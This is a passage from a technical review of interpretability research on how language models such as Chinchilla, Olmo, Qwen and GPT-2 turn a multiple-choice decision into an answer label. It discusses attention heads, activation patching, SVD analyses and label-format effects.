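The evidence for these layers is weaker than that for the content gatherers, because it comes from a calculation on an unaltered run, and Lieberum and colleagues reported no patching of the MLP outputs at the labels. The calculation shows what a correct letter head could copy if it gave a label its full attention, but not how much worse the model would perform without those layers.

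### What the proposed circuit leaves open

Lieberum and colleagues combined these findings in a diagram of the circuit and stressed that they had not validated all of it. The support for each link varies:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter heads raise the correct letter's logit | Direct effects, and a joint patch with the other output nodes | Tested |
| Content gatherers set the queries of the correct letter heads | Path patching | Tested |
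| MLP layers at the labels supply the letter to be copied | Calculation from model weights and activations | Calculated, not patched |
| The same MLP layers supply the keys at the labels | None | Open question |
| Later heads strengthen the gatherers' signal | Effect on the queries and attention patterns | Role only hypothesised |
| Amplification heads strengthen the correct letter heads' output | Attention patterns and late position | Hypothesised |

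The path patching also covered only the correct letter heads. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the other output heads share parts of the same circuit but did not trace their inputs. They didn't know whether the single letter and uniform heads get their values at the labels in the same way as the correct letter heads, or how the MLP layers at the labels reinforce the token's identity.

The largest gap in the explanation is at the start of the path. Lieberum and colleagues left open how the model gathers the meaning of an option at its last token, and how the content gatherers find the right option. They speculated that a gatherer's query contains a compressed form of the question, which matches the option whose content resembles it. The circuit explains much of how the model turns a choice into a letter, but little of how it makes the choice.

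Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied why four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters give up a correct answer when the prompt includes a persuasive passage for a wrong one. In each model they found a few middle-layer heads that resemble the content gatherers. These heads, which they called decision heads, attend from the final token to the newline that closes an option and copy the option's identity from there.

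When Llama 3 8B ran on the prompt with the persuasive passage, giving its main decision head the attention pattern from a prompt without the passage raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average. Replacing the head's entire output raised it by 47 points, so the passage acted on this head mainly by changing where it attends. The option's identity was already present at the newline, which fits the idea that a content gatherer can pick up more than the answer text. The evidence for this is still indirect for Chinchilla, whose content gatherers attend to the last token of the answer text itself.

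Sun and colleagues also had a different view of how such a head finds its option. They approximated the match between query and key as a score read from each option's key, multiplied by a factor from the query that is the same for all options. Under this approximation, the query controls how sharply the head focuses, while the options are already ranked at their end tokens. When the researchers raised one option's score, all four models chose it more often.

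This is good evidence that the keys can steer the choice. It is weaker evidence that the query lacks information about the question, because the approximation assumes that the query affects all options alike. If the keys also rank the options in Chinchilla, the model compares each option with the question before the content gatherers act, and researchers would have to look for how it chooses an answer in its earlier processing of the options.

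## What the correct letter heads read, and where the explanation failed

Path patching showed that the content gatherers influence the correct letter heads through their queries, but not what those queries contain. A query that leads a head to the label B might encode the letter B, the second place in the list, or the position of one particular token in the prompt. On an ordinary question all three lead to the same label, so the attention pattern alone can't distinguish them. Lieberum and colleagues wanted a description that could predict what the six correct letter heads do when the labels change, and they hoped to write it as pseudocode, a short informal program with meaningful variable names.

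### One informative term out of four

Lieberum and colleagues split each query and each key into its average over many prompts and the part that a particular prompt adds to that average, which we can call the deviation:

query = mean query + query deviation

key = mean key + key deviation

The queries come from the final token and the keys from the four labels. The mean key is an average over all four labels, so it is the same for A, B, C and D. Multiplying out the dot product of query and key gives four terms:

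| Term | Does it differ between labels? | Could it identify the correct label? |
|---|---|---|
| mean query · mean key | No | No |
| query deviation · mean key | No | No |
| mean query · key deviation | Yes | Only if the keys mark which label is correct |
| query deviation · key deviation | Yes | Yes |

The two terms with the mean key add the same amount to all four labels, so they can only change how much attention the labels get compared with the rest of the prompt, not how the head divides that attention among them.

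The mean query is the same on every prompt, so the term that combines it with the key deviation could identify the correct label only if that label's key changed when its option was correct. The algorithm that counts wrong options would work this way. Lieberum and colleagues averaged each term over 1,024 prompts, 256 for each correct letter, and found that in all six heads only the product of the two deviations varied with the correct answer. So either the mean query contains no general test for correctness, or the keys contain nothing that such a test could match.

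The mean query may still be useful. The correct letter heads attend almost only to labels, so Lieberum and colleagues hypothesised that the mean query separates labels from all other tokens. On this view, the rest of the query picks a particular label.

### Three dimensions and a tetrahedron

To study the part that picks the label, they used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They pooled each head's query deviations and key deviations from 1,024 prompts so that the same directions would describe both. In all six heads, the first three directions accounted for about 65–80% of the variance, and each further direction added much less. For the values, which they analysed separately without subtracting the mean, three directions accounted for 80–90%.

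A head's queries, keys and values have 128 dimensions in Chinchilla, so reducing them to three is a large compression. But we would also expect three if the keys differ mainly by label. Four cluster centres that average to zero span at most three dimensions, because the fourth is always minus the sum of the other three. Whether the heads still work without the other 125 dimensions matters more.

Lieberum and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first replaced the queries, keys and values with their three-dimensional versions and recalculated each head's direct effect, which hardly changed. They then tested the total effect by swapping attention between prompts. In the earlier example, they would run the law question, whose answer is A, but compute the heads' attention from the sociology question, whose answer is C, using its query at the final token and its keys at the labels. They changed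 the attention only at the final token because they had built the approximation from queries at that token and keys at the labels, and it might be wrong elsewhere.

The three-dimensional queries and keys had the same effect on the loss as the full ones. Both did worse than the joint patch of all 45 output nodes, because this test altered only the six correct letter heads. The claim that compression does not reduce performance therefore applies only relative to the same six heads at full size.

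For L40 H62, Lieberum and colleagues plotted the deviations along the three directions. The keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries pointed the same way as the keys of the correct letter, but were much less cleanly separated. They speculated that the keys are the same whichever answer is right, while the spread of the queries reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer. In each of the six heads, the average directions for at least two letters overlapped substantially.

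Sun and colleagues later found that the outputs of Llama 3's main decision head form a tetrahedron. Three directions explained 84.54% of the variance in those outputs. The residual stream showed little separation by option before this head and four distinct clusters after it. When a persuasive passage changed the model's answer, the head's output jumped from one corner to another instead of drifting away from the correct one. This does not replicate the Chinchilla result, because decision heads attend to the options' end tokens and not to the labels. A head that passes on one of four choices could well produce four clusters whatever information it uses.

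A search guided by a proposed variable, like the one Wu and colleagues ran on Alpaca, can find directions that fit the proposal but don't reflect how the model normally works. SVD avoids this because it takes no proposal as input, but Lieberum and colleagues noted that it is more likely to miss directions that matter. SVD ranks directions by variance, and a direction with little variance can still affect the attention.

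### How a vector can keep its direction and lose its effect

A small example, with invented numbers, shows how a tetrahedron of keys can select a label. Suppose the four key deviations are:

| Label | Key deviation |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1) |
| B | (1, −1, −1) |
| C | (−1, 1, −1) |
| D | (−1, −1, 1) |

Suppose also that B is correct and that the query deviation equals B's key, (1, −1, −1). The dot product with B's key is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With A's key it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and it is also −1 with C's and D's keys. If we ignore the rest of the prompt and the division by √d, the softmax gives B about 95% of the attention.

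Now shorten the vectors without turning them:

| Change | Score for B | Score for each other label | Attention to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 | 95% |
| Query halved | 1.5 | −0.5 | 71% |
| Query and keys halved | 0.75 | −0.25 | 48% |

The query points exactly along B's key in every row, so their cosine similarity is always 1. But the softmax turns a gap between scores into a ratio between weights. A gap of 4 gives B about 55 times the weight of each other label, while a gap of 1 gives it only 2.7 times. In the bottom row, the head would copy a blend that is less than half B, with about 17% from each of the other letters.

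### Changing the labels

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". If so, the key at the second label should mean "second item" whether the label is B or Q. They altered the prompts in several ways and repeated the attention swap, using the three directions they had found on the ordinary prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result with three-dimensional queries and keys |
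|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons instead of line breaks between options | No significant difference |
| One-line introduction removed | No significant difference |
| Random capitals as labels, such as O, E, B, P | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| Digits as labels: 1, 2, 3, 4 | The heads seem to contribute nothing, and the model itself does poorly |

Changing the separators and the introduction shows that the heads don't depend on the exact formatting. These changes can't show whether a key encodes a letter or a position in the list, because the labels are still A, B, C and D in their usual order.

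With random capitals, the swap should work as well as before if the three dimensions encoded only the place in the list, and fail completely if they encoded only the letters A to D. It partly worked, and Lieberum and colleagues concluded that part of the subspace generalises to other letters and part is specific to ABCD.

The results with digits are harder to interpret because the researchers had to change more than the labels. Chinchilla would have treated a bracketed digit as a single token, so they wrote the labels with a colon instead. They also changed the ending of the prompt and added up the probabilities of several ways to write the answer, including the number as a word. Even so, Chinchilla answered badly without any intervention. The researchers observed informally that the values at the digits seemed intact but the heads paid almost no attention to them, so the failure seems to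 lie in the match between queries and keys.

The digits are therefore weaker evidence against the "Nth item" reading than the random capitals. When the model can't do a task, its heads may fail for reasons unrelated to how they represent lists. The toy example also suggests that if only the deviations had shrunk, the heads would have spread their attention more evenly over the four digits. Their attention was instead near zero on all four, so the digits may also have failed to match the part of the query that separates labels from other tokens.

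Lieberum and colleagues then compared the queries and keys from the altered prompts with the original key clusters. In L40 H62, the keys usually pointed in almost the same direction as the original ones, and the cosine similarity of the queries was mostly above 0.6. The vectors changed more in length than in direction. They almost always extended furthest along the original directions when the prompt kept its ABCD labels. They were shorter with random letters and shorter still with digits.

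As in the toy example, the second label's key has a similar direction whatever the label is, but with unusual labels the queries and keys are too short to focus the attention as sharply. The similar direction suggests that the subspace does contain something general about place in a list. Lengths and directions do not fully determine which label is chosen, because attention depends on how the four labels compare. Changing all four keys alike could leave the choice intact, while a smaller change to one key could alter it.

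The vectors could be shorter for at least two reasons. The heads might combine a general place feature with a feature for the particular letter, and random capitals remove the letter feature. Or they might use only a place feature that is strong for ABCD lists and weak for others, because the training text contained many lists labelled ABCD and few labelled, say, XPBG. Lieberum and colleagues raised both possibilities and favoured the first in their conclusion, though the shorter vectors fit either one.

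In a purely positional explanation, the query would encode something like "token 110" and each key would encode its own token number. Lieberum and colleagues argued against this based on prompt length. They drew the two prompts in each swap independently, so a label that is token 110 in the sociology question might be token 95 in the law question, where token 110 could be an ordinary word. A query for token 110 would match the label's key from the sociology question, but it would also match that word, which would take some of the attention. Under this explanation, the swap should therefore work badly with both full and three-dimensional vectors.

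The clusters are stronger evidence. Across 1,024 prompts of different lengths, the label B appears at many different token numbers. If the keys mainly encoded those numbers, the keys for B would be scattered, but they form a tight cluster. This excludes token numbers as the main signal but not as a minor one, and Lieberum and colleagues considered the explanation only partially ruled out.

The values behaved differently from the queries and keys. The heads performed poorly on other labels when the researchers used three-dimensional values, so the researchers kept the full values in the tests above. We should expect this if the values encode the token's identity, because directions that distinguish A, B, C and D need not include one for Q. The heads may also be unable to raise the logits of some other labels at all, since the matrix that turns what a head reads into what it writes has rank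 128 and can't represent every token separately.

### Separating place from letter

The mixture was hard to separate because B is always the second label in the ordinary prompts, so the SVD could recover only the sum of whatever encodes "second" and whatever encodes "B". The model may not have learned to separate them in training either, since distinguishing the two would help little if B nearly always labels the second option.

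Labelling a list C, A, D, B would distinguish an item's position from its label, since the second item would no longer be the one labelled B. In the post about the study, Nanda mentioned shuffled labels as a way to track the "line labelled B" feature, while random letters or numbers preserve the place in the list. Wiegreffe and colleagues later tried unusual labels in open models, and work that Wong and colleagues connect to the Chinchilla study treats the answer position as a separate variable.

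Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a more direct way to separate two things that a head matches on. For a given query, they take one set of keys that match it on a chosen feature and another set that don't, and keep everything else the same. They multiply every number in the query by every number in the key, which gives a matrix, and average these matrices within each set:

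difference = average(query × key, feature matches) − average(query × key, feature doesn't match)

Whatever doesn't depend on the chosen feature cancels out. An SVD of the difference then gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and the corresponding directions in the keys. In a small artificial model where Lee and colleagues knew the right answer, the method found the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both features. Otherwise, the features shared dimensions and the method could not cleanly recover them.

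They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that put nine objects in nine lettered boxes and ask, for example, which box the jam is in. Nine attention heads attended to the correct box often enough to study. These heads matched on the order in which the object appeared, usually in two or three dimensions, and on the object's identity, usually in nine or ten. Exchanging either the order part or the identity part of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from one box to the other. Exchanging both parts moved most of it, while exchanging the same number of random directions had a negligible effect.

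This shows that a single head can match on place and identity at once, and that researchers can measure how much each contributes. It makes a mixture in Chinchilla more plausible, but the two cases differ. In the box prompts, the object comes before the letter of its box, so the key at the letter can contain the object's identity. In a multiple-choice question, the label comes before its answer text, so the key at the label cannot contain the answer's identity. The method also requires researchers to choose in advance which features to look for, and it left part of the attention score unexplained in the example that Lee and colleagues broke down.

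### The pseudocode

Lieberum and colleagues summarised what they had learned in a seven-line program that describes a correct letter head at the final token. In words, it does the following:

1. Read an item number from the residual stream at each position. These are the keys, and the program calls them `item_nums`.
2. Read the number of the correct item from the residual stream at the final token. This is the query, `correct_item_num`.
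3. Take the dot product of the query with each key and choose the position where it is largest.
4. Read which token stands at each position. These are the values, `token_identities`.
5. Take the token at the chosen position and raise its logit.

They acknowledged that this is essentially the standard attention mechanism with new names for the query, keys and values. The explanation therefore depends on how accurately those names describe them.

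The most misleading name is `item_nums`. Tests showed that the head does not work equally well on the labels ABCD, VXYZ and 1234, although the name suggests that the second item has the same number in all three. Across these label sets, the vectors for the second item point in similar directions but have different lengths, and the program has no variable for length. Lieberum and colleagues gave the labels 1, 2, C, D as a case where this might matter. The program treats that list like any other, but in the real head the keys for C and D might be longer than those for 1 and 2, so the head might favour the last two options even when the first or second is correct.

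The program simplifies the heads in three other ways. Step 3 chooses one position, whereas a softmax divides attention among positions, and in the toy example the sharpness of the choice depended entirely on the length of the vectors. The program leaves out the part of the query that may separate labels from other tokens, which the researchers' diagram of the head includes. Step 5 can raise the logit of any token, but the researchers suspected that the real heads might not be able to do this for every label.

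They saw a trade-off between a description that is faithful to the model and one that is easy to reason about. Code may be good enough for a coarse account of how a whole circuit works, but a more detailed analysis probably has to use the vectors and matrices themselves. Nanda wrote that the heads "kind of" tracked the place in the list but that the result was "pretty messy". Nanda guessed that such features are messy in models of every size and that researchers could study them more productively in small ones.

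### Multiple-choice heads on ordinary text

Lieberum and colleagues studied the heads only on multiple-choice prompts. Their knowledge-free test suggests that the results extend to other multiple-choice questions, but they gave no evidence about what the heads do in ordinary text. Picking out the Nth label in an exam question may be one case of a more general function, or a head that does this may have several unrelated functions.

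Studying a head on a narrow task can obscure its main role. Several studies of particular tasks had found heads that consistently favoured the wrong answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined one of them, L10 H7 in GPT-2 small, over the whole training distribution. It found that the head mainly acts when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, and that it lowers that token's logit. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact and improves the model's calibration overall. The heads in the earlier studies pushed against the right answer only because that answer was a word already in the prompt.

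*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study heads across all kinds of text. The tool shows the passages where a head attends most strongly and plots the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation. It can also break an attention score into pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key, using a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). A feature here is a direction in the model's activations, extracted by a separately trained network, that usually corresponds to a recognisable property such as "the current token is a year".

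They applied HeadVis to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One early head was already known to help measure the length of a line of text by attending from one newline to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as the 1 and 776 of 1776. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the plots. But a test with different years showed that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not visible in the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

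HeadVis covers a multiple-choice head, which Luger and colleagues call the answer selection head, but not a correct letter head. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) use "answer selection head" for heads that carry the correct answer forward, and measure their attention at the newline after each option's text. These heads are therefore closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads.

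None of the passages that most activated the answer selection head were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues were not surprised, because such questions are a small part of all text and a model is unlikely to devote a whole head to them. Unlike those of the line-length head, the answer selection head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud without clusters.

The feature pairs were more informative. On a multiple-choice question, the head matched a query feature for being about to give an answer with a key feature for a correct answer, and copied the label stored at that answer's position. On a sentiment classification function and a dialogue between two speakers, the head used different features in a similar way. The key marked some content as relevant, the query indicated that the model was about to produce matching content, and the head copied the marked content.

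To check whether this was one behaviour, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked at which other features ended up closest to it. Those features also marked various kinds of relevant content. They point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights bring them close together. The same was true of the query side. Their best guess was that the head has one broad function, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what it is about to mention.

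They were not fully convinced, because they had looked at only a handful of examples. They also had no description precise enough to test against every passage, and wrote that they were "nowhere near a complete description" of the head. Lieberum and colleagues had the same difficulty with their pseudocode three years earlier, when they studied a different kind of head with a less capable tool.

The result also affects how to interpret the tetrahedron, because a head can show four neat clusters on ABCD questions and still use many more dimensions on other text. If Chinchilla's correct letter heads are similarly broad, the three dimensions describe how they handle one kind of prompt, and "Nth item in a list" may be a special case of a more general match. This is only an analogy, since nobody has published such a study of the Chinchilla heads. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*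 (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which makes it much easier to look for comparable heads in other models.

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions that Anthropic gave it, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came before each question. In the answer selection heads, features for harmful content in the keys interacted with a refusal feature in the query and lowered the attention scores, so the heads often attended to the wrong option. Weakening the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Anthropic presented this work as preliminary, but it is direct evidence that a description of these heads based on ordinary questions would not have predicted this behaviour.

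## Repeating the analysis in small open models

Outside researchers had no access to Chinchilla, so they had to look for its circuit in other models. Lieberum and colleagues had left open whether other models would use a similar algorithm. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied that question in three families of publicly downloadable models: Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba. The largest had 8 billion parameters.

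### A task that supplies the answer

Lieberum and colleagues had limited the effect of missing knowledge by choosing subjects that Chinchilla knew well. Wiegreffe and colleagues removed the need for knowledge by writing the answer into the prompt. In their task, Copying Colors from Context (Colors), a prompt contains the statement that corn is yellow, followed by a question about corn's colour, with yellow and three wrong colours as the options. The question about the green door is a later variant of this task.

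Each prompt starts with three solved examples, and the test uses 105 other questions. The researchers first asked the models to name the colour without any options, and every model got every question right. If a model then fails the multiple-choice version, the cause must be how it handles the options and labels.

They also checked whether each model stays correct when the format changes. They put the right answer to each question in each of the four positions, using three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4), which gives 12 prompts per question. For each label set, they averaged accuracy over the four positions, so a model that always outputs the same label scores 25%. They judged each model by its lowest score across the three sets.

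Many models were perfect or nearly so on Colors but far from perfect on MMLU and HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. Their errors on those two benchmarks therefore came mostly from the difficulty of the questions rather than from matching answers to letters. For the internal analysis, Wiegreffe and colleagues chose the best model of each family: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. "Instruct" marks a version trained further to follow instructions. All three models scored more than 20 points above chance on all three tasks.

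### One layer and one head

Wiegreffe and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the final token, one layer at a time. Suppose yellow is option A in one prompt and option B in another, and they patch from the second prompt into the first. Later layers continue from the patched vector, but their heads still read the first prompt's options. If the choice had already reached the final token by the patched layer, the model now answers B. Otherwise, later heads get the answer from the first prompt's options, and the model still answers A.

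In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patching changed the answer on Colors only from layer 24 onwards. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, though layers 22 and 23 had a small effect. When the researchers patched the parts of a layer separately, most of the effect came from the attention heads of layer 24. On a sample of HellaSwag questions, a single head was responsible for it. The layers that mattered for the choice had different numbers in Llama and Qwen, but each model had one to three of them.

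This head resembles Chinchilla's main content gatherer, L24 H18, which also moves much of the information about the chosen answer to the final token. The shared layer number is a coincidence, since layer 24 is less than a third of the way through Chinchilla's 80 layers but three quarters of the way through Olmo's.

We can't conclude that the two heads work the same way, because Wiegreffe and colleagues identified Olmo's head by its effect on the answer and did not report where it attends or which later heads use its output.

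The patching results were much cleaner in Olmo than in Chinchilla, where the total effects of single nodes varied widely between prompts. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. The paired prompts for Olmo were two orderings of the same question, which differ mainly in where the answer appears, while those in the Chinchilla study also differed in subject and length.

### From the choice to the label

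To see how the choice becomes a letter, Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last, and read off the logits. This technique is called vocabulary projection or the logit lens. The direct effects in Chinchilla come from the same calculation, applied to single components.

Vocabulary projection can miss an answer that a layer holds in directions the unembedding does not yet turn into the right token, so a low score in an early layer is uninformative. It is also not an intervention, so it can't show that the model uses the information it reveals. Patching avoids both problems. In Olmo, patching showed that the choice was present from layer 24, but under vocabulary projection the correct label's logit rose most at layers 26 and 29. The researchers suggested that the model needs a couple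 of layers to translate the choice into a token.

These layers were largely the same on Colors, HellaSwag and MMLU, though Olmo's accuracy on them differed widely. Chinchilla also used largely the same nodes for MMLU and for its token-matching test. Both models seem to turn a choice into a label in the same way, however hard the choice is.

Few heads raise the label in either Chinchilla or Olmo. Chinchilla's output nodes included 32 of its 5,120 heads. In each of Olmo's late layers, one to four of the 32 heads contributed noticeably to any label, and these heads generally also favoured one label over the others. Some had letter-specific roles, like Chinchilla's single letter heads.

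The two studies differ most on the MLP layers. In Olmo, the MLP at layer 29 raised the logits of all four labels by about the same amount, and the attention heads of layers 26, 27 and 29 put the correct label ahead. In Chinchilla, 13 MLP layers were among the output nodes, and most of them favoured one or two particular letters.

Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A layer that raises all four letters equally has a net direct effect of zero, so the list of output nodes could not have contained a layer like Olmo's. But the scoring does not explain why Chinchilla's 13 layers favoured the correct letter on average and Olmo's hardly did. The two models may divide the computation differently.

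With three solved examples in the prompt, Olmo's last three layers raised the logits of all the labels and gave the predicted one nearly all the probability. Without examples, its accuracy was similar, but the predicted label did not score as far above the rest of the vocabulary, and layer 28 temporarily lowered the labels' scores. The examples therefore seem to help the model mostly to recognise that a label should come next, which is the part of the task that Lieberum and colleagues excluded.

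### Unusual labels and a late switch

When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, vocabulary projection at intermediate layers of Olmo and Qwen showed noticeable probability on A, B, C and D, though none of these were labels in the prompt. The probability then switched abruptly to the actual labels, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. The same happened with the labels O, E, B and P. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, the probability on A to D stayed negligible at every layer. The researchers did not describe this switch for Llama.

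Patching in Olmo agreed with this. The layer at which a patch takes effect depended on what it had to change:

| What the patch brings in | Layer at which it becomes decisive |
|---|---|
| A different place for the answer, with labels A/B/C/D in both prompts | 24 |
| Random letters as labels | 29 |
| Digits as labels, with the answer in the same place | 29 |

Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested that layer 24 may encode the answer's position in the list, and layer 29 the token at that position. Olmo would then work out that the answer is, for example, the second option before looking up its label.

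This fits the partial success of the "Nth item in a list" interpretation of Chinchilla's correct letter heads. It may also explain why A to D appear when the prompt does not contain them. In most lists in the training data, B labels the second option, so the direction for "second" may overlap with the direction that raises B. Vocabulary projection would then show B until a later layer replaced it with Z. If this inference is right, the early probability should go to the letter that matches the answer's position, whereas a general tendency to answer with A to D would spread it over all four letters.

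Chinchilla had far more trouble with digits than Olmo did, and Olmo handled them without first going through A to D. So this difficulty is specific to Chinchilla, or to the altered prompt its tokenizer required, and is weak evidence about language models in general.

All of these patches were at the final token. Wong and colleagues objected that such experiments can miss a choice the model has already made at an earlier token. Layer 24 is therefore where the choice reaches the final token in Olmo, but Olmo may make the choice in an earlier layer.

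### When the skill appears in training

The Allen Institute for AI also publishes checkpoints of Olmo, which are copies saved during training, so Wiegreffe and colleagues could test when the model learned the format. They tested a series of checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter base model on Colors. Over about 652,000 training steps, accuracy went from close to chance at step 80,000 to close to 100% at step 100,000. Some checkpoints that did well on Colors still did poorly on the harder benchmarks.

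The jump in accuracy looks less sudden in the model's logits. Accuracy only requires the correct label to score higher than the other three. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, it did so by only a small gap in logits. The gap widened with further training until the model gave most of the probability to the predicted label. Even at the end of training, the gap on MMLU and HellaSwag remained small when the model answered correctly, so learning the format did not make it confident on harder questions.

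A model in the early state may do badly when researchers score it by label, even on questions it can answer. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, notes that predicting a label is not natural for a model trained purely to continue text. Researchers who follow it score a model both by label and by answer text and report the better result.

### Size is no longer the obstacle

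Later models support Lieberum and colleagues' suspicion that the smaller Chinchilla models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in their training data. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, extended the Colors task and tested four models without solved examples. They also used a set of school science questions, which require some knowledge:

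| Model | Parameters | Colour questions | Easier science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 92% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | 100% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 100% | 73% |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 6% | 3% |

GPT-2 small could score below 25% because the test took the model's highest-ranked token as its answer, even if that token was not a label.

Qwen 2.5 0.5B has one fourteenth the parameters of Chinchilla 7B, which stayed at chance on a test that also required no knowledge. The tests differ, but both only require the model to give the label of an option that repeats something in the prompt. A network of half a billion parameters is large enough to learn this.

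A small model can still lack the skill. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes how early versions of a 3-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions with whole paragraphs that contained the right answer, although the prompt had asked for just the letter. Its developers treated the problem as a gap in the training data. Without enlarging the model, they added artificial training examples in which it has to name the label of a given option.

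More training text doesn't necessarily close the gap either. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reproduced the published result of OLMo 2 1B, a later and smaller relative of Wiegreffe and colleagues' Olmo. After 4 trillion tokens of training, nearly three times as many as Chinchilla had, OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9% on MMLU by label. The same checkpoint averaged 61.5% over ten benchmarks, using the better of the two scoring methods for each. Missing knowledge probably explains part of the MMLU result. Still, a model with half as many parameters had learned the format and this one shows little sign of having done so, which suggests that the content of the training data matters. The comparison is loose, since these models differ in much besides the number of multiple-choice questions they were trained on.

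In the Chinchilla family, the skill of matching answers to labels emerged only at scale, which was one of the two reasons for studying the task at 70 billion parameters. Some smaller models from other families also have the skill, so researchers can now study it in a model that runs on a single graphics card. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 336 heads and 28 MLP layers, so measuring the total effect of each one on 128 pairs of prompts takes about 47,000 runs, compared with 665,600 for Chinchilla, and each run takes far less compute.

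Lieberum and colleagues also chose a large model to find out whether circuit analysis works at that scale, and no result from a small model can settle that. Small models do make the question easier to answer, because researchers can now compare the same behaviour at different sizes. In 2023 there was no working small circuit to compare with Chinchilla's, so researchers could not tell whether the messy results came from the model's size, the task or the methods.

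### GPT-2's bias towards A

Models that fail at the task can also show what the skill requires. Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, studied why the four GPT-2 models tend to answer A wherever the correct option stands. They used only questions whose correct answer was not A, so every A was an error. These are the percentages of questions on which each model answered A:

| Questions (number of options) | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
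|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two names completes a sentence (2) | 45.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Logical deduction (3) | 63.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| Which year is later (4) | 32.1 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| School science (4) | 54.6 | 91.6 | 97.6 | 69.9 |
| Common sense (5) | 34.8 | 81.5 | 99.6 | 97.7 |

The first row is the task on which Wang and colleagues traced their circuit in GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 models do it well when they only have to continue the sentence, but fail when the same names appear as labelled options. They also kept answering A when Li and Gao filled the options with random characters or words, so this bias toward A does not depend on the content. The second-largest model was the most biased, so the bias does not shrink steadily with size.

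Li and Gao used vocabulary projection to trace the bias towards A mainly to a few late MLP layers. An MLP neuron always writes the same vector, scaled by how active the neuron is. In each model, one or a few neurons wrote vectors that raised the scores of A or of words like "a" and "an". In GPT-2 large, the neuron was 1541 of layer 34. The last one or two layers of each model slightly favoured the correct label, but not enough to overcome the bias. Some heads also attended more to A than to the correct label.

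They then edited these neurons' output vectors:

new vector = old vector − unembedding of A + 8 × unembedding of the correct label

After the edit, GPT-2 large answered at least 96.7% of the questions correctly. This shows that one neuron can override the bias. But as the formula is written, the edit itself supplies the correct label, so the result gives no evidence that the edited model can match an answer to its label. Swapping the attention on A with the attention on the correct label helped much less, and worked well only for one head of GPT-2 medium on the two-name questions.

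The bias seems to appear when the MLP layers raise the labels' scores and no attention head raises the correct label above the others. In Olmo, the MLP layers raise all the labels' scores by similar amounts, and the attention heads determine which label scores highest. In GPT-2, the MLP layers favour A, and the heads do too little to correct it. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested that the small gaps between labels in their early Olmo checkpoints may explain why such a small edit can reverse the preference.

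### Label-copying heads in a vision-language model

Models that have learned the format can still do worse with some labels than with others. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 48 versions of the same prompts that differed only in labels and punctuation. Which model ranked highest depended on the version.

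One cause is how a model divides text into tokens. In some models, a bracket and the letter after it become a single token, so the token for the letter alone, which the model must output, never appears among the options. When this happened, accuracy fell by an average of 43 points for LLaVA-1.5, 31 for LLaVA-OV, 18 for Qwen2-VL and 5 for Phi-3.5, and did not fall for two other models.

For Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers looked for heads that attend to the labels when the model gives its answer. They measured how decisively each head settled on one label, as the gap between its largest and second-largest attention weight on the labels. Four heads were among the ten most decisive for uppercase letters, lowercase letters, digits and Roman numerals alike. These heads were more decisive for the labels with which the model was more accurate:

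| Labels | Attention gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.10% |
| Uppercase letters | 0.648 | 79.58% |
| Greek letter names (alpha, beta, ...) | 0.620 | 76.69% |
| Digits | 0.543 | 75.45% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.34% |

The pattern resembles that of Chinchilla's correct letter heads, which attend less sharply when the labels are unusual. But the Greek names don't fit neatly with the idea that a label works well because it was common in training. They are rarely used to label options, yet Qwen2.5-VL did better with them than with digits. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model, they came within a point of digits and were well ahead of Roman numerals. Words without an order, such as key, desk, tree and sea, did much worse in both models.

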